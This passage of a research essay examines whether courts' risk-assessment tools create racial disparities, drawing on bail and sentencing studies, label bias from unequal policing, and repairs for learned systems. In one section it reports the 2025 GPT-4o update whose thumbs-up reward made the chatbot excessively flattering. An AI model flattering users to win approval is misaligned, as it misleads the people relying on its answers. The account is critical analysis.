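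The racial gap did widen in the courts where the low-risk recommendation made the most difference. The working paper attributes this to Black defendants' higher scores and to judges being more willing to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. This result covers one subgroup of judges, so it deserves less confidence than the statewide one. It does suggest that the statewide result arose because many judges paid the tool little attention.

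Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a similar pattern in a study by Ho. Judges generally gave Black and white defendants with the same score equally harsh sentences. But when the tool recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges declined more often if the offender was Black. Black offenders received probation 6 percent less often than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Like the Virginia figures on departures, these figures describe how judges treated the tool's advice, and judges may have been just as unequal without it.

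### The randomized trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomized field trial of a risk-assessment tool in court, covering 1,891 cases. The court gave the PSA's results to the judge in some cases and withheld them in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize two analyses of the trial, by Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025). When the judge saw the PSA's results, the decisions agreed with its recommendations 70 percent of the time, but the rates of false positives and false negatives were about the same as without it. The analyses also found no significant difference by race or gender.

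The 70 percent may overstate the tool's influence, since a judge who agrees with a recommendation would often have made the same decision without it. Raji and Liu (2025) also point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the trial involved only one judge, who saw the PSA's results only for even-numbered cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score half the time may disregard it, or may learn what tends to produce a high score and use that knowledge in every case. Either response would make decisions in the two halves of the trial more alike. Raji and Liu therefore doubt that the result shows what would happen if the court used the PSA in all cases.

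A single judge also cannot reveal differences between judges, which produced most of Kentucky's racial gap.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably large, which seems fair for measuring the overall effect but not for measuring how the effect differed by race. The main outcomes occurred in about 30 percent of cases, so with half the cases in each arm, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Comparing the effects on Black and white defendants would have a margin of at least 8 points, even if the cases divided equally by race. The trial could easily have missed a racial difference of 8 points, the size of the one in Kentucky.

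### When overrides help

A judge who overrides a score can correct a mistake or introduce one. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations were less accurate than the judge's own decisions and had more false positives, so always following them would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied overrides by 62 bail judges and handled missing outcomes much as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm and others made worse ones. The better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of missing court or being arrested again.

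To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers added details from case files, such as homelessness and the pretrial officer's recommendation. These details helped a model predict the decisions of the better judges, but not those of the worse ones. This suggests that good overrides draw on relevant facts that the score leaves out. For instance, Kentucky's tool gave extra points to people without a permanent address. A local manager of the Bail Project, a charity that helps defendants, told The Intercept that its homeless clients do return to court when it helps them. A judge who knew a defendant had such help would have good reason to disregard those points.

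The contrast between good and bad overrides is suggestive at best because it comes from only 62 judges. It is also about accuracy, and a judge who predicts well might still treat Black and white defendants unequally.

### Experiments and reviews

Laboratory experiments, unlike courts, can hold the facts of a case constant. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to predict the risk posed by defendants and showed some participants an algorithm's assessment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the advice made predictions more accurate, though still clearly worse than the algorithm's own. It reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

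Green and Chen's result shows that people can respond to advice differently depending on the defendant's race, even when no election or local politics is involved. But experiments of this kind typically recruit members of the public online and give them a short written summary of each case. The participants predict what will happen, and a mistake only reduces their payment. A judge has to decide what to do, hears from lawyers and sees the defendant, and may end up in the news. The size of a racial effect in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to its size in court.

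Two systematic reviews cover research outside the laboratory. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower with risk assessment, and the odds of reoffending 15 percent lower. They considered more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that using the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but they also noted a shortage of good studies. Their finding is some evidence against a large effect everywhere, but much weaker evidence about particular places. The Kentucky example suggests that an average can hide large differences between courts.

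### Whether judges should follow the advice more closely

If judges' overrides widen the racial gap, stricter compliance with the recommendations could narrow it. It probably would have in Kentucky, where full compliance would have cut the gap in lenient bail from 9.3 points to 3.3.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated sentences in Virginia under full compliance, and the estimated racial disparity depends on what low-risk people receive instead of prison. If no low-risk person goes to jail or prison, Black defendants' sentences become about 18 percent longer relative to white defendants'. If low-risk people whom the guidelines would send to prison get a year in jail instead, and high-risk people get the sentences judges usually give to similar offenders, the relative length falls by 7 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change.

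Researchers have reached different conclusions about replacing New York judges' decisions with an algorithm's. In a simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, an algorithm could cut jailing by up to 42 percent without increasing crime, and also reduce racial disparities. But the algorithm that Arnold and colleagues tested had a wider racial gap in release rates than the city's judges, 10.4 percentage points compared with 7. Following an algorithm's advice reduces disparities only if the advice is fairer than the judges' own decisions, which depends on the tool, the cutoff and the court.

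The field studies support a limited version of the claim that courts' use of risk scores creates racial disparities. Using the scores created a racial gap in Kentucky and may have widened an existing one in the Virginia courts that relied on them most. Elsewhere, researchers have mostly failed to detect a change in either direction, perhaps because the tools changed few decisions or because the studies were too small. There is also no good evidence that a tool in use has narrowed a racial gap, although supporters often hope the tools will do so.

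All these comparisons treat people with the same score as equally risky. If biased arrests or unequal inputs have inflated Black defendants' scores, a judge who follows every recommendation will reproduce the error, and a study of overrides will not detect it.

### The Loomis warnings

Courts have mostly responded to these problems by telling judges to be careful. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant in Wisconsin challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a COMPAS score whose formula was secret. *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, explains that the secrecy made it impossible to check whether the score depended on improper factors, and that Loomis objected specifically to the use of gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed courts to keep using the scores, but not as the deciding factor, and required written warnings in reports that contained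 them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The warnings state that the formula is a trade secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether such tools class too many minority offenders as high-risk. No study seems to have tested whether these warnings change sentences. The Dane County trial also took place in Wisconsin, but it tested the PSA in bail decisions, not the COMPAS warnings at sentencing.

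These warnings may not help much. A judge who reads that a score may be too high for minority offenders does not learn how much too high, or whether the problem affects the person in court. One judge might mentally lower every Black defendant's score, while another might ignore the scores altogether. Ignoring them would also mean ignoring recommendations for leniency, and in Kentucky the judges who responded least to those recommendations tended to have the most Black defendants.

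## Tests that can tell the explanations apart

Most of the evidence about risk-assessment tools consists of scores and later arrests. Either unequal policing or a difference in behaviour could produce the entire racial gap in rearrests, and both explanations can fit these data equally well. To choose between them, researchers need information from outside the arrest records. Without it, they can still calculate how wrong the records would have to be to change a conclusion.

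### Two worlds with the same data

An earlier example described two groups that reoffend equally often but face different chances of arrest. The table compares that example with a case in which the police treat both groups alike. All figures are percentages.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal policing: reoffend | 40 | 40 |
| Unequal policing: share of reoffenders arrested | 50 | 75 |
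| Unequal policing: have a new arrest | 20 | 30 |
| Unequal offending: reoffend | 40 | 60 |
| Unequal offending: share of reoffenders arrested | 50 | 50 |
| Unequal offending: have a new arrest | 20 | 30 |

If police never arrest innocent people, a group's rearrest rate is its reoffending rate multiplied by the share of reoffenders who are caught, and both numbers are unknown. Group B's 30 percent rearrest rate could result from any reoffending rate between 30 percent, if every reoffender is caught, and 100 percent, if three in ten are caught.

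The two worlds can also have the same arrest rate at every score. Suppose 45 percent of the people flagged in group B have a new arrest. In the world with unequal policing, 60 percent of those flagged reoffended, and in the world with unequal offending, 90 percent did, but the file of scores and arrests is identical. Calibration, predictive parity, error rates and the AUC are all calculated from that file, so they are the same in both worlds, however large the sample.

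Unequal policing can distort the inputs as well as the outcome, and one distortion can hide the other. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models a tool that counts markers such as past arrests and flags anyone with enough of them. Two groups reoffend equally often, but heavier surveillance gives extra markers to people in one group who will not reoffend. For example, suppose the tool uses three independent markers and flags anyone with at least two, and 40 percent of each group will reoffend. Each marker appears in 60 percent of future reoffenders in both groups, but among everyone else it appears in 20 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The false positive rate is then 10 percent in A and 22 percent in B, and 81 percent of flagged people in A reoffend, compared with only 67 percent in B. If police arrest 62 percent of the flagged reoffenders in A and 75 percent of those in B, half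 of the flagged people in each group have a new arrest, so the tool passes a test of predictive parity that measures reoffending by arrests.

### Evidence from outside the arrest records

The most direct way to test whether a gap in arrests reflects biased arrests or a real difference in offending is to measure offending independently. A survey that found equal offending would support the biased-arrest explanation, and one that found a gap as wide as the gap in arrests would count against it. The victim surveys and drug-use surveys showed that the answer can differ by type of crime. The test works only if people in both groups, or their victims, report offences equally accurately.

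In *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate whether people with the same risk score offend equally often, which group averages cannot show. They did this by adding simulated unseen offences to real arrest records. At the same PSA new-arrest score, Black people had more arrests on average than white people. But at low scores they had fewer estimated crimes than white people, as the biased-arrest explanation predicts. At high scores the result was mixed, and depended heavily on how concentrated the researchers assumed unseen offences to be among people with many arrests.

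Checking a second outcome can show whether a finding depends on the police. Biased arrests become a more likely cause if a racial gap appears for rearrests but not for missed court dates, and a less likely cause if it appears for both. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more confidence in outcomes that do not depend on police resources, such as missed hearings and parole breaches. That seems right for missed hearings, which the court records itself, but less convincing for parole breaches, which are noticed only if someone is watching. The test also assumes that the two outcomes have similar causes, but a person who misses a hearing because they had no transport is not necessarily more likely to commit a crime such as burglary.

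Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the near-random assignment of judges in New York to test whether missing outcomes cause the disparity. The gap grew slightly once they allowed for the unknown behaviour of jailed defendants, whereas it would have disappeared if selective release were the cause. The method also needs some very lenient judges. Many studies of this kind assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would, but Arnold and colleagues do not have to. Their method cannot separate the two worlds, because its outcome still includes rearrest, and a judge who released everybody would see rearrest rates of 20 and 30 percent in both.

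To test whether judges add to the disparity, researchers compare decisions about Black and white defendants with the same score. Harsher decisions for Black defendants suggest that judges do, but only if equal scores mean equal risk. That assumption fails under unequal policing, because fewer people in group B reoffend at the same score, so a judge concerned with crime would have reason to treat them more leniently. Arnold and colleagues also note that judges learn things at the hearing that are missing from the data, which could explain some differences at equal scores.

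Comparing outcomes before and after a policy change partly avoids this problem. If judges had the same extra information all along, it cannot explain why a racial gap widened when a court began using a tool, as happened in Kentucky. A gap that stayed the same would count against the tool's use as a cause. The comparison assumes that nothing else changed the gap at the same time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is hard to establish because courts often adopt tools as part of a wider reform. New Jersey, for example, nearly eliminated cash bail in 2017 when it also began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment.

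A change in policing could distinguish unequal policing from unequal offending. If police began to arrest half of the reoffenders in each group, group B's rearrest rate would fall from 30 to 20 percent under unequal policing but stay at 30 percent under unequal offending. Ending arrests for marijuana possession would be a rough version of this test for one offence, as long as other offending and its policing stayed the same.

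### How much hidden reoffending would change a finding

Without such evidence, researchers can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large a bias in the records would have to be to overturn a finding. In their 2020 paper on COMPAS, Fogliato and colleagues define α as the share of a group who reoffended without being arrested. They set α to zero for Black defendants, as in the scenario described earlier, and ignore false arrests. They call both assumptions implausible, but α can also be interpreted as how much more hidden reoffending there is among white defendants than among Black defendants.

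Let N be the number of white defendants, U the number with no new arrest, and F the number of those whom the tool flagged. If αN of them secretly reoffended, the true false positive rate lies between

(F − αN)/(U − αN) and F/(U − αN).

The true false positive rate is lowest if the tool flagged all the hidden reoffenders and highest if it flagged none. In ProPublica's file, N is 2,454, U is 1,488 and F is 349. If α is 5 percent, there are about 123 hidden reoffenders, and the true rate is between 17 and 26 percent, compared with a measured 23 percent.

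By this formula, the white false positive rate would match Black defendants' 45 percent only if α reached about 29 percent and every hidden reoffender were in the low-risk class. The gap in false negative rates would remain even if all 349 white defendants who were flagged but not arrested had reoffended. The white rate would then be 35 percent, compared with 28 percent for Black defendants.

Counting hidden reoffending by white defendants cannot narrow the racial gaps in both false positive and false negative rates. It would raise white defendants' false positive rate only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23 percent of the hidden reoffenders, and lower their false negative rate only if COMPAS had flagged more than 52 percent.

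ProPublica's finding is less certain if the reoffenders who were never arrested are Black, which is plausible for violent crime. By the same formula, the gap in false positives would close if about 14 percent of Black defendants had reoffended without an arrest and COMPAS had flagged all of them. The gap in false negatives would then widen.

Calibration is much more fragile. COMPAS passes the calibration test when researchers use arrests, but with an α of 4 percent for white defendants, it might fail, depending on the hidden reoffenders' scores. With an α of 7 percent, it would fail whatever their scores. In the most extreme case, 20 hidden reoffenders, fewer than 1 percent of the white defendants, would be enough if they all had a score of 8, where the racial difference in rearrests was already widest. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many could share a score, the number rose to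 30.

Those 20 people are a worst case, and a tool can fail a significance test by a small margin. Still, anyone who defends COMPAS as a calibrated predictor of crime has to assume that reoffenders of both races escape arrest at almost the same rate.

Sensitivity analysis can also weaken a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data and found that white offenders had fewer new arrests than Black offenders with the same score. If 6.9 percent of the white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could still be calibrated to actual reoffending. In that case, adjusting it to match arrests would introduce an error and widen the racial gap in scores.

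*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents software that calculates such bounds for many measures and for several biases at once. Across 14 standard datasets, biased outcomes upset predictive parity more easily than the other measures. On one dataset, 5 percent wrong labels and 5 percent missing people together were enough to make a test of equal error rates uninformative.

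Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds. If police arrest reoffenders of each race at random, those arrested are a representative sample, so the measured false negative rate is the true one. ProPublica's figures of 28 and 48 percent would then be correct no matter how much arrest rates differed by race. But people with long records probably attract more police attention, so the assumption is doubtful. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible to see which ones the result depends on.

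### Time to rearrest

Most tests of calibration count arrests within a fixed period. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) instead examined how soon people in the same COMPAS risk class were rearrested. They followed 8,690 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data from their first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the records. The percentages below are not adjusted for how long each person was free.

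| COMPAS class | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest | Chance of so large a gap if race made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 492 of 2,179 (23%) | 409 of 2,362 (17%) | 0.05% |
| Medium | 547 of 1,538 (36%) | 252 of 799 (32%) | 41% |
| High | 563 of 1,416 (40%) | 147 of 396 (37%) | 66% |

For each day after release, the researchers compared the number of arrests so far with the number they would expect if both races had the same arrest rate. They then shuffled the race labels 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone could produce at any point in the follow-up. The real gap first exceeded that limit on day 270 in the low-risk class, and never exceeded it in the other two classes.

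The low-risk result held when Han and colleagues compared only people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale, and when they moved a random tenth of the Black low-risk defendants up one risk class and a tenth of the white medium-risk defendants down one. After they adjusted for other recorded characteristics, Black defendants' arrest rate was still 25 percent higher than white defendants', with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9 to 43 percent.

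The evidence for the gap became strong enough on day 270, but the gap may have begun earlier, and a larger sample might have revealed it sooner. The results for the other classes are also weaker than they look. The high-risk class has only 396 white defendants, so a simple comparison there has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, roughly the size of the gap in the low-risk class. Flores and colleagues' figures had already shown a six-point gap among low-risk defendants.

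The study provides good evidence that Black and white people with low COMPAS scores have different chances of arrest, but it cannot establish why. Han and colleagues assume that race does not affect the timing of a new arrest among people with the same score and circumstances. Under this assumption, any gap between people with the same score must come from their circumstances. They suggest housing, jobs and support after release, but had no data on these, and they acknowledge that differences in enforcement may contribute. If police arrested Black reoffenders about 30 percent more often than white reoffenders, equal rates of reoffending would produce the gap in the table.

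Han and colleagues found no racial difference in returns to custody without a new offence. This second label gives some information, but such returns depend on who is under supervision as well as on how people live. Separating the new arrests by offence would be a better test. A gap mainly in drug arrests would point towards policing, and a gap mainly in robbery arrests would point towards behaviour or circumstances.

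### Why the shares need not add up to 100 percent

Even with perfect data, researchers may be unable to divide the disparity into, say, 40 percent from biased arrests, 30 percent from the label and 30 percent from judges. Suppose Black defendants have on average two more recorded arrests than white defendants who behave the same way, and a tool adds three points for each arrest. Equal policing would remove the whole six-point gap, and so would dropping arrests from the formula. Each cause therefore accounts for 100 percent of the gap, so the shares add up to 200 percent and can't be used to divide it.

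Epidemiologists have the same problem, because diseases often need several causes at once. *Educational note* describes Rothman's model, in which a disease occurs when every component cause in a set is present, and one factor can belong to many sets. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) cites a global study in which the shares of oesophageal cancer deaths due to five risk factors add up to 115.8 percent.

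They also analysed deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. They attribute 19.7 percent to smoking alone, 18.5 percent to chewing betel quid alone, and 27.1 percent to the two in combination. Ending betel chewing would therefore prevent 45.6 percent of the deaths and ending smoking 46.8 percent, but ending both would prevent only 65.3 percent.

ProPublica's error rates show a similar pattern. The gap in false positive rates was about 21 points. If Black defendants had white defendants' base rate and nothing else in Chouldechova's identity changed, their false positive rate would fall from 45 to 27 percent, closing 81 percent of the gap. Changing the other terms instead, as described earlier, would lower it to 38 percent and close 31 percent of the gap, so the two shares add up to 112 percent. If we start from white defendants' false positive rate and substitute Black defendants' values,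 the base rate closes 69 percent of the gap and the other terms close 19 percent, for a total of 88 percent.

Biased arrests may be one reason the measured base rates differ, so even if base rates account for 81 percent of the gap, biased arrests could contribute more than the remaining 19 percent. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar mistake about breast cancer. Because the major risk factors account for 25 percent of cases, some people have inferred that the other 75 percent have no known cause.

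Causes can also build on each other over time. In a field experiment in *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025), racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring. In the courts, a biased arrest could raise someone's score and lead to detention, which might make another arrest more likely. We then couldn't attribute any share of the later arrest to the police alone or to the judge alone.

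Some percentages don't add up because they are shares of different totals. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example of two exposures that never occur in the same person. Their separate shares add up to 54 percent, but their joint share is 44 percent, because the formula calculates each share as if the other exposure caused no cases.

The published figures for risk scores also use different totals. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attribute two thirds of the racial gap in New York judges' release decisions to unequal treatment of people with the same misconduct potential. Their 76 percent figure for the algorithm is a share of the gap in its recommendations, so the two numbers cannot be combined. Even within one experiment, the result depends on the measure. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that the same predictions from their model increased the disparity by 20.58 percent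 on one measure and by 28.5 percent on another.

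## What each explanation implies for repairing learned systems

Each explanation for the disparity calls for a different repair, and a repair aimed at the wrong cause can leave the disparity in place or add a new error. In the earlier example, 20 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B have a new arrest. If 40 percent of each group actually reoffend and police catch more of the reoffenders in group B, a designer who knew this could weight recorded arrests to double group A's rate and raise group B's by a third. The model would then correctly treat the groups as equally risky. But if 60 percent of group B reoffend and police catch half the reoffenders in each group, the same weights still give 40 percent for both groups, and the model underestimates group B's risk by a third.

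| Diagnosis | Repair | Risk if the fault lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrest one group more readily | Independent measures of offending, or reweighted arrests | Reweighting hides a real difference in offending |
| The label is the wrong outcome | A new label | Biased arrests or unequal decisions carry on as before |
| Inputs differ between people who behave alike | Fewer or adjusted inputs | The tool loses information that predicts behaviour |
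| Fairness criteria conflict | A public choice between them | Officials debate values when they could correct an error |
| Reoffending rates really differ | Action on causes, and support instead of detention | A faulty score keeps selecting the wrong people |
| Judges use the scores unequally | New recommendations, training and monitoring | Judges follow a biased score more closely |

### More data and better data

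People often respond to a biased model by collecting more data about the group it treats badly. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven public datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS file. They trained models on deliberately damaged data and tested them on undamaged data. Their main measure was how much more often the models predicted a good outcome, such as a high income, for members of the advantaged group who really had it than for members of the other group who did.

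Biased labels did far more damage than removing every member of the disadvantaged group from the training data, which usually made little difference. In census data on income, relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners widened the gap between men and women from 8 percentage points to 21, and relabelling all of them widened it to 55.

More data with the same bias can be worse than no data. When a fifth of the good labels were reversed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it in six of eight comparisons. This result is only suggestive, because five of the six differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

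In the COMPAS data, by contrast, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants stayed between 15 and 21 points even when Ceccon and colleagues relabelled every Black non-reoffender in the training data as a reoffender. This is probably because the recorded characteristics predict race poorly, with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.93 for gender in the income data. When a model's inputs do little to distinguish Black defendants from white ones, falsely labelling Black defendants as reoffenders raises everyone's scores. White defendants' error rates also got worse, so the stable gap does not mean that the biased labels were harmless.

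Ceccon and colleagues could detect the damage only because their test data did not contain it. A court that trains and tests a tool on arrests cannot detect it this way. It could still make a narrower repair by dropping drug possession arrests, where the evidence of bias is strongest, from both the inputs and the label for everyone. Dropping arrests for violent crimes would discard useful information, since there is little sign that police over-arrest Black people for those crimes.

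### Inputs that let a model copy the bias

If nobody can correct the labels, a designer can try to limit what the model learns from them. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested several ways of doing this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as correct, then created a biased version by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b points from women's. When b is 1, women score an average of two points lower than equally good men.

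The researchers trained a model to predict the biased scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model produces to represent text. Each application's résumé, essays, reference letters and transcripts were represented by about 1,000 numbers. The model did not receive the applicant's gender, but a second model could predict gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996.

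To measure the resulting bias, Isley and colleagues made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and other cues. They proved that the average difference between the two predictions should be

bias = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

The −0.67 is the difference when the model learns from the true scores, a slight bias against men. The 0.912 measures how strongly the cues affect the model's inputs. On average, the male version looked 91 percentage points more likely to come from a man. The formula gives men an advantage of about 1.2 points when b is 1 and almost 4 points when b is 2.5. The measured bias closely matched these predictions. If the programme admitted the top fifth of applicants, the model would admit almost no women at the highest level of bias, and the class would have lower true scores.

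Hiding names, pronouns and similar cues was not enough. A model could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 0.81.

Another method is to average the predictions for the male and female versions, which guarantees that changing the gender cues makes no difference. But averaging also adjusted for the original model's slight bias against men, which was the wrong fault to correct, and so it penalized women. That bias disappeared when the researchers gave the model better information about academic performance, so it came from the embeddings and not from the officers' scores.

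For the method that worked best, Isley and colleagues worked with admissions officers to turn what the officers say they look for into a rubric of 396 measures: 335 on academic record, 39 on reference letters, 14 on essays and 8 on work history. A language model scored every application on each measure. The model trained on these measures showed almost no gender bias, however biased the scores it learned to predict, and it selected more women and a stronger class than the alternatives. This method applies Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' finding that fewer inputs can give better predictions when labels are biased.

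The rubric model was less accurate than the others at predicting the biased scores but more accurate at predicting the true ones. A university that had only the biased scores would probably have rejected it.

The test favoured the rubric, because programme staff helped write the rubric and the officers' scores served as the ground truth. The injected bias also depended only on gender. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels can still distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate factor. For example, if women do more public service, scores biased against women may lead a model to give public service too little weight.

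That limitation is serious in criminal justice. The PSA already resembles a rubric, with nine facts that most judges would consider relevant, but its false positives are still unequal across racial groups. Any court's rubric would include criminal history, which police decisions affect. Removing hidden signals of race is also likely to help less with a tool that uses a few recorded facts than with a model that reads whole application files.

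### A new target

When the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing, the repair is to train the model on a different label. More data of the same kind would only help it predict the wrong outcome more precisely, as would have happened with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness.

A similar fault affected the chatbot ChatGPT in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind it, and users complained that it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to the company's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward signal (a score that training pushes a model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people may also approve of an answer because it flatters them. OpenAI said it believed the update's changes had together weakened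 its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025, *2nd May 2025*).

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before launch, but it judged the results partly by the same kind of ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, reports that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because of the good results with users. A test based on approval could not show that approval was the wrong target, just as a test based on arrests cannot show that the arrests are biased.

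Collecting ratings from more users, or from a more representative group, would not have helped if they liked flattery too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback and describes a plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is probably a better target, since people may tire of empty praise or find that it misled them, but it still measures approval. For many tasks, correctness would be a more direct target.

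The comparison with courts is limited because the flattery was not a disparity between groups. Anyone could also check an answer against the facts or judge whether an idea deserved praise, but a court usually has no such check on reoffending. And changing the label cannot fix faults in the arrests or the judges' decisions.

Some systems predict badly, and the right repair for them is a more accurate model. Liu and colleagues describe outside tests of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients. Hospitals find out who developed sepsis, so they can measure these errors and check whether a new model reduces them.

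### Choices that training cannot make

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy every definition of fairness. Training cannot determine which definition matters most, because the algorithm minimizes whatever error its designer specifies. The designer therefore makes that choice even if nobody discusses it, often without having to defend it in public.

Legislatures and courts can take responsibility for the choice by publishing the threshold, the errors they expect in each group and their reasons. People should be willing to defend the consequences of the option they favour, whether those are any extra crime and needless detention from equalising error rates or the unequal false positive rates from a single threshold.

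Imposing a fairness criterion on a model is a poor substitute for finding its fault. One popular technique removes all information about group membership from the inputs, which forces the model to select each group in proportion to its share of applicants. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 40 places, and the best 40 applicants are 25 women and 15 men. The technique would admit about 20 of each, so five women would lose their places to weaker male applicants. The technique is meant to protect women from biased labels but would harm them here, which is why Isley and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

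The opposite mistake is to treat a correctable error as a conflict of values. PATTERN's general score is miscalibrated by race, and its error rates also differ by race. Officials can correct the miscalibration without first choosing between definitions of fairness.

### Support in place of better prediction

If two groups really reoffend at different rates, a better model will measure the difference more precisely but will not reduce it. Mayson and Green therefore favour supporting high-risk people and addressing the social causes of crime.

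Support can change the outcome a tool predicts, and some of the better evidence for this comes from education. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System suggested that predicting which pupils were at risk had little or no effect on their success. The studies differ in many ways, but they fit the idea that a warning helps mainly when someone acts on it.

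Missed hearings are probably the closest equivalent in the courts. Text-message reminders, rides and childcare directly address ordinary reasons for missing court, much as an adviser can address a missed course requirement. The Georgia State result cannot show how many more defendants would appear with this help, and it is even less informative about violent crime, whose causes are harder to remove.

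The amount of support may matter more than the accuracy of the predictions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants need a ride and the court can pay for 100 rides. If it chose people at random, it would reach about 30 of those who need one. Perfect predictions would let it reach 100, and a larger budget could let it reach all 300. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that an agency may achieve more by adding resources than by improving how it rations them.

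However, support does not correct a biased score, so people whose offences never led to an arrest may not receive it. Some support also requires drug tests and frequent check-ins. If officers watch one group more closely as a result, they will record more violations in that group, and its later scores may rise.

### Changing how people use a score

A more accurate formula would not have closed most of Kentucky's racial gap, because much of it arose from judges responding differently to the same recommendation. Changing the recommendation or monitoring how often each judge follows it would address that problem more directly. Liu and colleagues warn that reforms made by changing a model are fragile, because staff who disagree with the goal may ignore the model. In a large pilot study of a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

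Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a more encouraging result from a trial in child protection. In the US county they studied, teams of about five social workers decide each weekday which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30 percent. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the chance of a child entering foster care within two years, and they did so in at least 73 percent of those decisions. The trial had a sample size of 4,681 and involved about 170 workers, whereas the Dane County bail trial had one judge.

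Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose workers could see the score, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Without the score, workers investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar underlying risk factors. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, at rates similar to other low-scoring children, and Grimon and Mills did not detect an offsetting increase in harm.

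This is good evidence that a score can reduce unequal scrutiny, but weaker evidence about the safety of Black children. They made up only 4 percent of the sample, so the trial could have missed a moderate increase in harm. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the score halved the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income, but these reductions were not statistically significant.

The workers sent more investigators to children who later proved to be at risk of harm, but not to high-scoring children as a whole, so they were not simply following the score. Their notes suggest that having the score spared them from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. In simulations, workers with the score did better than the score alone, and relying on the score alone might have led to disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income families.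 Forcing workers to follow the score would therefore have been the wrong repair here, although in Kentucky stricter compliance would probably have narrowed the gap.

The label in this trial had the same weakness as arrests, because a child's removal to foster care depends partly on the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure harm with data from outside the agency. Courts have no comparable record of offending, so a similar trial of a bail tool could measure detention, missed hearings and new arrests, but not undetected crime.

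Equity improved more in larger teams, but working in a group may not always help, because each member might leave the checking to the others. The same could happen in a team of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence).

A developer who tested each agent separately could miss such a fault, and more training on solo tasks might not fix it. A court can likewise miss a fault if it tests only its formula. But shared responsibility is not always harmful. If Albright is right that shared blame made Kentucky's judges more lenient, the value of that change depends on whether they had been jailing too many people out of fear.

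### Less discriminatory alternatives

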